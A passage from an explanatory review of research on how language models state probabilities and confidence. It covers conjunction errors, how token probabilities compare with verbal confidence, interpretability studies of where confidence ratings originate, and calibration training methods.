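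The base models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their training text. The bias scores compare answers to two versions of a prompt, so they don't test whether several probabilities add up correctly. Owusu and colleagues' anchoring results fit the general pattern, since both the base and instruction-trained versions of their models shifted their answers toward irrelevant numbers.

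Many developers also train models on human preferences, rewarding the kinds of responses that people rate highly. This could push stated probabilities up if raters prefer confident answers, or towards the middle if they prefer cautious ones. Itzhak and colleagues studied instruction data, so their experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The clearest test would be to ask one model the same probability questions before and after preference training.

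### Favorite numbers

Models might also write certain numbers because those numbers are common in text. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, explains why this could happen even when a question has one right answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given the input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). If the model's estimates of how well each output fits the input are uncertain, it will lean towards outputs that are common in general. For example, if "73" fits a question three times as well as "70", but "70" is ten times as common in text, the model will favor "70" by 10 to 3.

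When McCoy and colleagues asked five models to count the words in a list, accuracy often peaked at multiples of 10. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the number was in text (0.84, ignoring sign) than with how large it was (0.70). The experiment tested counting rather than stated probabilities, but a similar effect of number frequency could plausibly explain why Dai and Wang's models used a narrow set of round numbers to report confidence.

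Rounding can make a set of probabilities add up to too little or too much. If a model rounds three probabilities of 33% to 30%, they add up to 90%. If it rounds six probabilities of 17% to 20%, they add up to 120%. A tendency to give round numbers can therefore explain small contradictions, but it explains a consistent excess only if those numbers are mostly too high for the question. Asking for answers on a different scale, such as 0 to 73, could test this. If the model's judgments are biased, the errors should stay at the same percentages of the scale, but if it just tends to give certain numbers, the errors should stay at those numbers and so appear at different percentages.

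### Reading between the lines

Some people may take "bank teller" to exclude feminists when they see both options, but this probably can't explain all human errors. Costello and Watts review experiments that prevent this reading, for instance by adding "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option. The error rate in these experiments usually falls to between 10% and 50%.

If this explanation applies to models, they should make more errors when both statements appear in one prompt, because a separate question offers no contrast. But Jhang's two open models overrated combinations on average only in separate calls. Contrast between the options can't explain those errors, though it might have contributed to Jev's, since Jev received both options.

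Suggestibility could affect answers to separate questions, because asking whether Tomasz belongs to a birdwatching club may itself hint that he does. But if it raised the probability of every claim by the same factor, it couldn't make "A and B" more probable than A. It would have to raise the probabilities of combinations more, perhaps because they mention more details.

### Why quantum models allow some errors and not others

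Some psychologists explain conjunction errors with the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In their models, answering one question can change a person's state of mind before the next, so the probability of "A and B" depends on which part comes first.

In these models, a state of mind is an arrow of length 1, and each possible answer is a direction. The probability of an answer is the square of the cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction. Suppose "feminist" is 30° from the arrow and "bank teller" is 75° from it, on the same side. Their probabilities are 75% and 7%. To judge the combination, a person considers the more likely part first, which turns the arrow to point at "feminist". "Bank teller" is now only 45° away and has a probability of 50%. The probability of the combination is therefore 75% × 50%, or 37.5%.

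That is far above 7%, so the model allows the usual conjunction error. But the result can't exceed 75%, because the second step multiplies the first probability by a number no greater than 1. The combination can therefore be more probable than one of its parts but never more probable than both. Similar limits apply to "or", and the probabilities of an event and its negation always add up to 100%. People do make double errors, so Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues added noise to a later version of the theory to account for them.

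GPT-5 made almost no double errors. This fits the earlier, noise-free version, but small random variation could also explain it. Imannezhad and colleagues acknowledge that their main evidence for the quantum account, the strong correlation between "and" and "or" errors, may appear only because GPT-5 made so few errors. Stronger evidence would come from questions on which GPT-5 often rates a combination tens of points above one part but never above both.

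## Do stated probabilities agree with token probabilities?

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer in at least four ways. The results often differ, but this isn't always a sign of incoherence, because the methods measure different things.

### Four numbers for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote the novel *Middlemarch*, and it answers "George Eliot". That was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so both names are right. Before answering, the model gave "George Eliot" a probability of 0.45, "Mary Ann Evans" 0.35, "Jane Austen" 0.12 and everything else 0.08. The four measures could come out like this:

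- The token probability of the answer is 0.45, the product of 0.5 for "George" and 0.9 for "Eliot" after "George". Many studies use the geometric mean instead, which doesn't shrink just because an answer is longer. Here it is 0.67.
- The share of repeated samples that agree is about 80% if the researchers count both names as the same answer, and about 45% if they compare only the wording.
- P(True) is 0.9 if the model, shown the question and the answer "George Eliot", gives "true" nine times the probability of "false".
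- The stated probability comes from another set of token probabilities, those of the numbers the model could write. If "95" has a probability of 0.6, "90" has 0.3 and "80" has 0.1, the model will most often write 95%, and its answers will average 92% over many runs at temperature 1.

### What token probabilities represent

Token probabilities mix uncertainty about a claim with uncertainty about how to word it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that if a claim has many paraphrases, each one may have a low probability. Adding up the paraphrases' probabilities would solve this for a name, but a complicated claim has too many paraphrases to list. A false claim can also have high token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows",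 where every word fits the ones before it.

Lettered options avoid the problem of wording because each answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the letter probabilities of Anthropic's largest models at the time were well calibrated. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. The letter probabilities seem to have measured how the options compared with each other more than whether any of them was right.

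P(True) also avoids the problem of wording, but it needs a separate prompt for each claim, and nothing in the calculation makes the results consistent with each other. A model could have a P(True) of 0.9 for "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" and 0.3 for "George Eliot did not write *Middlemarch*". The way the model calculates probabilities ensures that those of all possible next tokens after one prompt add up to 1, but it doesn't make the model coherent across prompts, as the trivia questions with totals far above 100% showed.

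Even a perfect model's token probabilities would depend on what the model was trying to do. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three cases, using a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time:

- If the model is completing a text about the coin, its probabilities should match what people write. People may write about heads more often than it happens, so "heads" might get 0.7.
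- If the model has to predict the next toss, "heads" is always the best answer, so it should get a probability of 1.
- If the model has to give the probability of heads, it should write 60%.

A model that gives the token "heads" a probability of 0.99 and then states a 60% chance of heads hasn't contradicted itself. The same applies to factual questions, where a model that has learned to give the best available answer may put nearly all its probability on one name, even if that name is only a guess.

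Training on human preferences pushes models in this direction because it rewards the preferred response rather than a faithful spread of responses. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of answer letters looked badly calibrated after such training. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which evens out the probabilities, largely fixed this on three tests. The probabilities therefore still contained much of the information about uncertainty, but their scale was distorted.

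In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) compared two open models' token probabilities with their stated confidence in each word of a translation. They found little or no correlation between the two. A low token probability needn't mean that a word is wrong, because several synonyms are often suitable. Both measures were similarly weak at finding the errors that human annotators had marked, so they may have been detecting different errors.

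Comparing stated probabilities with token probabilities doesn't settle what a model believes, if it believes anything. Token probabilities are part of the model's output, and experiments on its internal activations test what it believes more directly.

### Calibration and discrimination

Most comparisons use two scores. The first is expected calibration error (ECE), the "calibration error" in the earlier trivia results. Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, often ten bins from 0–10% to 90–100%. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

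ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The second score, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

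A confidence signal can have a good ECE and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. The model described earlier, whose confidence in every answer equals its overall rate of right answers, has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. A model that states 60% for every right answer and 40% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but an ECE of 0.4. GPT-4 came close to the first case when Xiong and colleagues had it reason through math problems. It gave 100% to every answer and got 93.6% of them right, so its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence was no help in telling which answers were wrong.

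*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model that can process images. The model identified food in about 100 photographs, first clean and then degraded in various ways. Its average stated confidence was between 87% and 90% in every condition, even when the images were so dark that it got only 22% right. On clean images, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.92 for token probability, though both signals had a low ECE.

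That comparison is weak evidence because the model made only about one mistake on the clean images. The images with strong glare are better evidence because the model made about 13 mistakes on them. There, token probability scored 0.91 and stated confidence scored 0.69. On the darkest images, where most answers were wrong, token probability no longer did better, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.68 for stated confidence.

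### Why the early comparisons disagreed

In 2022, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability on some types of question and worse on others. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", the calibration error was 0.16 for stated confidence and 0.34 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division problems with one right answer, it was 0.19 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability. This fits the problem of wording, because several right answers split the probability just as several paraphrases do.

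Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated, and typically close to 50%, when models judged their own answers without any examples. Calibration improved when the prompt included examples of judged answers or several other answers the model had generated to the same question.

A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probability in chatbots trained on human preferences. On science questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.22 for token probability, 0.20 for stated confidence in a single guess, and 0.06 for stated confidence when the model gave four guesses with a probability for each. On the same questions, Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its token probability with a single guess (ECE of 0.27 versus 0.22), but better calibrated with four guesses (0.15).

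However, Tian and colleagues couldn't see the token probabilities of most of these models. They estimated them by asking each question ten times and calculating the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then compared stated confidence with this share.

Xiong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about agreement between samples. With GPT-3.5 on five datasets, the average AUROC was 0.73 for agreement among five samples and 0.56 for stated confidence. The difference was much larger on grade-school math problems, at 0.93 versus 0.55. Agreement was also better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.19 versus 0.25.

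The two studies differ in at least two important ways, one of which is the type of question. A model can make many different errors in a long calculation, so its wrong answers probably differ between samples. But if it has learned a false fact, it may repeat it in every sample, especially after training that concentrates its probability on one answer. Tian and colleagues used only factual questions, which put agreement between samples at a disadvantage.

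The other difference is how they asked for confidence. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses with probabilities, the ECE of stated confidence fell to 0.18, about the same as the ECE of agreement. The AUROC of stated confidence, 0.65, was still lower than that of agreement.

### The same answers in different prompts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, removed many of these differences by comparing signals for exactly the same answers. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model wrote a short guess and the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and the grading the same throughout. They then calculated the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities after three different texts:

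- the question followed by "Answer:", with the guess as the model's reply
- the question alone, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply
- the original prompt, which asked for a short guess and a probability

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Token probability, question and "Answer:" | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.30 | 0.55 |
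| Token probability, original prompt | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Stated probability separated right from wrong answers better than token probability measured after a plain question, but worse than token probability measured in the original prompt. Changing from the first text to the third moved the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.19 on average, more than the gap's average original size of 0.15. The ECE gap moved by 0.29, about as much as its original size of 0.30. On each score, which signal was better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

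The average size of the error in token probability (ECE) was nearly the same in both cases, but its direction changed. Token probabilities averaged 0.15 after the plain question, where they were usually too low, and 0.73 in the original prompt, where they were always too high.

Most of the shift came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Adding that instruction, with "Answer:" still at the start of the reply, raised the average token probability from 0.19 to 0.56 and the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72. Also asking for a probability made little difference to the AUROC. The instruction likely helped because, after a plain question, the model might be about to write a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right. Consistent with this, the AUROC shifted much less when the models chose between lettered options, and which signal was better never changed.

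Earlier studies also differed in their prompts. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 of them and found that some took token probabilities from a prompt that also asked for confidence, while others used a prompt that didn't. Some studies didn't fully describe their prompts.

Stated confidence also depended on wording. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the models' replies and had the models write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted forms of the answer, the models gave the standard form a probability 11 percentage points higher than the first alternative on the dataset's list, although both were right. This breaks the rule that two descriptions of the same thing must have the same probability. On the same dataset, the models gave plausible wrong answers a probability about 2 points higher than the alternative form of the right one.

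### Letters, samples, percentages and hedges

A model can also express doubt in words, such as "it's likely that" or "I'm not certain, but". In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared such hedges with three other signals: the token probability of the chosen option letter, agreement among ten samples, and a stated percentage. They tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. To convert hedges into numbers, they had native speakers give probability ranges for 560 hedged answers, then estimated values for new hedges from the most similar rated ones.

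Letter probabilities had the best calibration on average, followed by agreement among samples and then hedges. Stated percentages had the worst. Some stated percentages were below 25%, which is incoherent if the model chose the most likely of four options, because the most likely option must have a probability of at least 25%.

The order changed when the researchers tested a smaller group of models on open questions, without answer options. Hedges had an ECE of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities. Both figures are poor, but the change in order is what we would expect from the problem of wording.

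Fine-tuning on instructions generally made letter probabilities and agreement better at separating right from wrong answers, but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedges. A comparison that uses only base models could therefore favor token probabilities more than one that uses chatbots.

The next table shows which signal did better in each study. "Stated" means a number the model wrote.

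| Study | Models | Better calibrated | Better at separating right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Stated with many right answers, token with one | Not compared |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and 2, Llama 2 | Usually stated, over sample agreement | Mostly stated for GPT-4 and Claude 2, on a related score |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Sample agreement, over stated | Sample agreement, over stated |
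| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL-2B | About equal | Token, except in very dark images |
| Marashian and colleagues | Aya23, Llama3-70B | Token-based measures | About equal |
| Kim and Kang | Five open models | Token on average, but it varies | Token in the original prompt, stated after a plain question |
| Terranova and colleagues | 23 open models | Token with options, hedges without | Token with options |

Token probability is the best choice for multiple-choice questions on open models. It can also work well for short free-text answers if researchers take it from the prompt that produced the answer, but it may need rescaling before they treat it as a probability. Repeated sampling works with any model and seems particularly useful for calculations, though it takes several times as much computation.

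Nearly all the direct evidence on token probabilities comes from open models, and mostly small ones. Terranova and colleagues note that the strongest commercial models often don't provide token probabilities, though Marashian and colleagues point out that some closed models return them for the chosen token and a few alternatives. The results may not carry over to the strongest current models, which tend to reason before answering. Once a model has written "so the answer is Eliot" in its reasoning, the token probability of "Eliot" in its final answer will probably be close to 1, however uncertain the reasoning was. Kim and Kang didn't test reasoning models.

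### From a number to a word and back

If a model uses words consistently, it should be able to turn a number into a word and the word back into roughly the same number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this with 19 models. They gave each model a probability from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. Each model did this 150 times. If 30 becomes "unlikely" and "unlikely" becomes 20, the error is 10 points.

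| Model | Average error, points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 |

Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points, so the last three models did worse than they would have by ignoring the phrase. Part of the error is unavoidable, because a model with only a few phrases can't distinguish every number. GPT-5.5 gave 15 different numbers in the second step, and even if it used them perfectly consistently, the average error would still be about 1.7 points.

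The larger models were therefore fairly consistent with themselves, but a reader may still understand their words differently. The researchers also asked the models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave higher numbers for most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. If a model uses "possible" to mean about 50%, many readers will take it to mean something less likely.

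Petridis and colleagues also added up the probabilities assigned to opposite words. "Likely" and "unlikely" totaled about 96% for the models and 85% for people. No rule of probability requires the total to be 100%, because "unlikely" is not the negation of "likely", and an event with a 50% chance is neither. The researchers nevertheless treat the shortfall as a failure of complementarity.

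## Does a stated confidence report something inside the model?

When a model writes "90%" after an answer, the number might reflect the token probabilities that produced the answer. It might instead come from a separate assessment of the finished answer, much as people sometimes say a name and then notice it's wrong. Or it could be a figure that commonly follows such questions in text, with little connection to the token probabilities or to any assessment. The gaps between stated and token probabilities can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have begun to examine and alter the calculations inside open models.

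### Where the number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. Each prompt showed a question and the answer Gemma had given earlier, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and Gemma then gave its rating.

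A language model processes text in layers, of which Gemma has 62. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which depend only on the text up to that point. The line break came before any mention of a rating. If its activations affect the rating, the model must have begun assessing the answer before the request. If the model makes its assessment only on request, they should have no effect. The researchers tested this in five ways:

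- **Steering** adds a fixed pattern to the activations. The pattern was the difference between the average activations in 25 high-confidence cases and 25 low-confidence ones. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35.
- **Patching** tests whether one position carries enough information to restore a result. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average values, the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the line break's original activations in a single layer recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Doing the same at the next token recovered none.
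- **Noising** tests whether a position is needed. Replacing the line break's activations with an average disrupted some of the ratings.
- **Swapping** moves activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had less effect, so the line break carries information about confidence and not just about the content of the answer.
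- **Attention blocking** stops one token from using another's activations. In a shorter prompt with a scale from 0 to 9, cutting the final token off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%.

The order of the layers suggests that information from the answer moves first to the line break and later to the final token. But this can't be the only route, since about four in five ratings stayed the same when the researchers blocked it. In the longer prompt, blocking the direct link had no effect, presumably because the information also passed through the instructions in between.

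These experiments also don't quite show that models assess their answers while answering. Gemma was reading an old answer, and the prompt began with a notice that it would see one. That notice may itself have triggered an assessment.

The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, and most of them held for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, however, noising the line break had no effect, probably because the model's written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

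### More than a token probability

Kumaran and colleagues used probes, simple formulas trained to predict something from activations, to measure how much the ratings depend on token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model calculates the answer's first token, had no effect on the ratings. Both results are evidence against the ratings being a simple readout of token probabilities.

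Probes alone would be weaker evidence, because they can detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe could predict the rating from the token after the line break, even though steering at that token had no effect.

The activations also contain information that the ratings leave out. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. They then compared how well three signals predicted which of the wrong answers Gemma would reject. Token probabilities did no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence scored 0.74 and a probe of the activations at the line break scored 0.96. Even so, Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers.

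### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

Other findings suggest that a model's stated confidence has little to do with whether the model is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked, and in Qwen2.5-7B the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's success rate.

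Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04 in every layer.

Two quantities can be related even if their directions are at right angles. On a chart of people's heights and weights, the axes are at right angles, but tall people still tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar therefore also removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, and a probe could still predict stated confidence almost as well as before. This is stronger evidence that the model stores most of the information about accuracy and stated confidence separately.

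The relationship also depended on the prompt. Using a different method based on average activations, Miao and Ungar found a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence. When it also had to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They conclude that reasoning contaminates the model's confidence, but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the prompt asked for the rating first. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, although the instruction to solve the problem might have.

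Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer the stated confidence on each problem. On math problems, this reduced the calibration error from 15 percentage points to 4 for Llama, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. The improvement shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy. But an outside program chose the size of each correction, so the result doesn't show that the models can report this information themselves.

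### A push towards high numbers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that produce high confidence in wrong answers. A Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, answered questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced confident wrong answers with the right ones and kept the cases where this made the model *less* confident. They then traced which components caused the difference.

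A small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for much of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones in these cases. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 1% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference.

The same components seem to respond to whether an answer is the model's own rather than whether it is true. When asked about Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", though Feilden was a politician. Across many such questions, replacing Qwen's answer with the correct one lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.5 on the researchers' scale. Replacing it with a plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered the preference by 7.7, and using an unrelated phrase, such as "board game", lowered it by 8.7.

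This is less surprising given how Zhao and colleagues chose their cases. They kept only the questions on which the right answer lowered confidence, so other replacements were likely to lower it too. On questions where the right answer *raised* confidence, the ten most important components were all different. The models may therefore also have components that respond to correctness, and the study doesn't show how the two sets combine on ordinary questions.

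### Do these results conflict?

The studies mostly describe different stages. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before the model had answered, so it had no finished answer to assess. Zhao and colleagues studied late components that help turn the model's activations into a number. A model could assess its answer at the line break, as Gemma seems to do, and late components could then raise the resulting number.

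Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to send it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

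That difference could arise even if confidence were only a poor estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its confidence will perfectly predict whether it answers, however often its answers are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that didn't reason, what remained still predicted whether the model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49).

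Activations right after the answer showed the same imbalance. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. The directions for the choice and for correctness were nearly at right angles.

Choosing whether to stand by an answer is almost the same task as rating confidence in it, so we should expect the two to agree. The weak link to correctness is more informative, because it suggests that stated confidence reports a real internal state, but one closer to a willingness to stand by the answer than to an estimate of the chance that it is right. This would reconcile Gemma's assessment at the line break with the separate directions that Miao and Ungar found. However, nobody has traced all these stages in a single model, and models with 3 billion parameters may work differently from those with 27 billion.

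### Training the report

Fine-tuning can bring stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used the probability that a model assigns to each number it could write as its confidence. If q(c) is the probability of writing confidence c, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty during training is:

penalty = Σ q(c) × (y − c)²

Suppose a model writes 90% with probability 0.8 and 50% with probability 0.2. If its answer is wrong, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70. If the answer is right, the expected penalty is about 0.06.

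The average penalty is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. If a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right, always writing 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for always writing 100%. In the ideal case, training would therefore also stop the number from varying between runs.

The researchers trained three models on one set of questions and tested them on five sets. Average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B.

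ConfTuner rewards a model when its stated confidence matches the facts, whether or not it also matches an internal state. A model could improve its score by learning that questions about minor footballers are hard and writing 30% for all of them, without assessing any particular answer. The number would then be more useful to readers, but it still wouldn't be a report of the model's assessment of its answer.

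*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studies Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Before the training described in the paper, the model gave close to the maximum confidence for 98% of its answers to trivia questions, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.55). Probes on its activations separated them better, with an AUROC of up to 0.84. At this size, the stated number looks much more like a default than a report of something inside the model.

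Cacioli had the model answer each training question ten times and set the question's target confidence by the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid training the model on false answers, the preregistered plan used only questions where its most common answer was right. Almost all the remaining targets were high, so the model had no examples that taught it when to express doubt. The AUROC fell to 0.51, which met the plan's criterion for stopping.

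In an exploratory rerun without the filter, the AUROC rose to 0.77. A control with the same targets shuffled between questions stayed at 0.50, so the model had learned more than a format. But the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% when it wrote 95%, so both numbers were too extreme. Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%.

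Like ConfTuner, this method trains a model to predict its accuracy, though Cacioli describes it as teaching the model to report its self-consistency, the agreement between its repeated answers. The targets were based on how many answers were right, which requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly self-consistent, but its target would be 5%.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, changed models' internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive their language was.

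### Faithful reports can still be incoherent

Even an accurate report of a model's confidence describes only the internal state that one prompt produced. If a model is asked in separate calls about two possible birth years for the same person, and its internal confidence in each is 60%, accurate reports will total 120%. Better reporting can't remove this error, because it is in the internal confidences themselves.

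Gemma's stated confidence, and perhaps any internal state behind it, can depend heavily on the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence ratings of the same answers under two prompts. One gave the rating instructions before Gemma answered, and the other gave them after showing the finished answer. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so one set explained only about 40% of the variance in the other. Gemma always chose its most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the difference.

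None of the training methods requires related probabilities to be consistent with each other. ConfTuner scores a model on its own answers, one at a time, and never on a rival answer or a negation. If every number matched the true probability, the set would be coherent, but training that gets only partway there doesn't guarantee this. Cacioli's model would do especially badly on three equally likely possibilities. If it can write only 5% or 95%, its three separate answers can't add up to 100%, because the only possible totals are 15%, 105%, 195% and 285%.

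### Is there a stable credence behind the answers?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. They consider it at least plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual experiments may not detect credences even if models have them, in which case most published claims about particular credences would be false.

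A more skeptical view is that models have no credences at all. On this view, a model calculates a new number from each prompt, and no lasting state inside it corresponds to its confidence in a claim. Filbry and colleagues came close to this view, concluding that models lack a persistent common representation of related events. The view also fits the ratings that changed with the order of the prompt and the trivia questions on which many incompatible answers got close to 100%.

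However, inconsistent answers alone don't establish this view. People's probabilities also change with the wording of a question, and few would conclude that people have no degrees of belief. A model might have an imprecise credence, such as a stable tendency to give a claim a probability between 50% and 70%. The prompt might then determine where in that range the answer falls.

Consistent answers don't rule out the possibility that a model calculates its probability afresh each time. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly coherent across separate calls in Potash's tests, but every prompt contained the evidence needed to work out the answer, so they could have done this. Questions that rely on a model's memory would be a better test.

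The best evidence that models have something like a credence is that their internal confidence affects what they do as well as what they write. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Whenever a model's reasoning reached an answer, they added an unfinished sentence about the model's confidence and recorded the number it would write. They used these numbers to find a direction that separates high confidence from low.

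Steering along that direction also changed how likely the models were to reconsider. In Olmo 3 32B, steering towards low confidence raised the probability of a word such as "Wait" coming next by 36 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 points. Across the three models, steering towards high confidence from partway through the reasoning shortened it by an average of about 1,300 tokens.

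Confidence also seems to guide whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%, even though it wasn't given a threshold.

A credence is about a particular claim, but a steering direction may be more like a general sense of certainty. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same direction with math, science and general knowledge questions. Strengthening it could make a model more decisive about everything without changing how likely it considers any one claim.

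Testing related claims would give stronger evidence. Researchers could show a model the claim that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and replace the activations just after it with those from a claim the model doubts. They could then ask how likely it is that someone else wrote the novel, without letting the model first write a number for the original claim. The answer should rise if the activations work as a credence, and stay the same if they only supply a number when someone asks about the original claim. Researchers could also use probes to estimate probabilities from the internal states for a claim and its negation, measured in separate calls and several wordings, and check whether these add up to 100% even when the stated probabilities don't.

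## Does incoherence reveal wrong answers, and does removing it help?

True probabilities are always coherent, so if a set of stated probabilities is incoherent, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can therefore detect some errors without knowing the outcomes. Working out which number is wrong, and what it should be, is much harder.

### A coherent set that always scores better

Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Exactly one of them will be true. The Brier score squares the gap between each probability and the outcome, which gives (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for the true one and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 for the false one, a total of 0.52. Giving 0.5 to each would total 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Lower is better, so 0.5 and 0.5 would score better whichever one turned out true.

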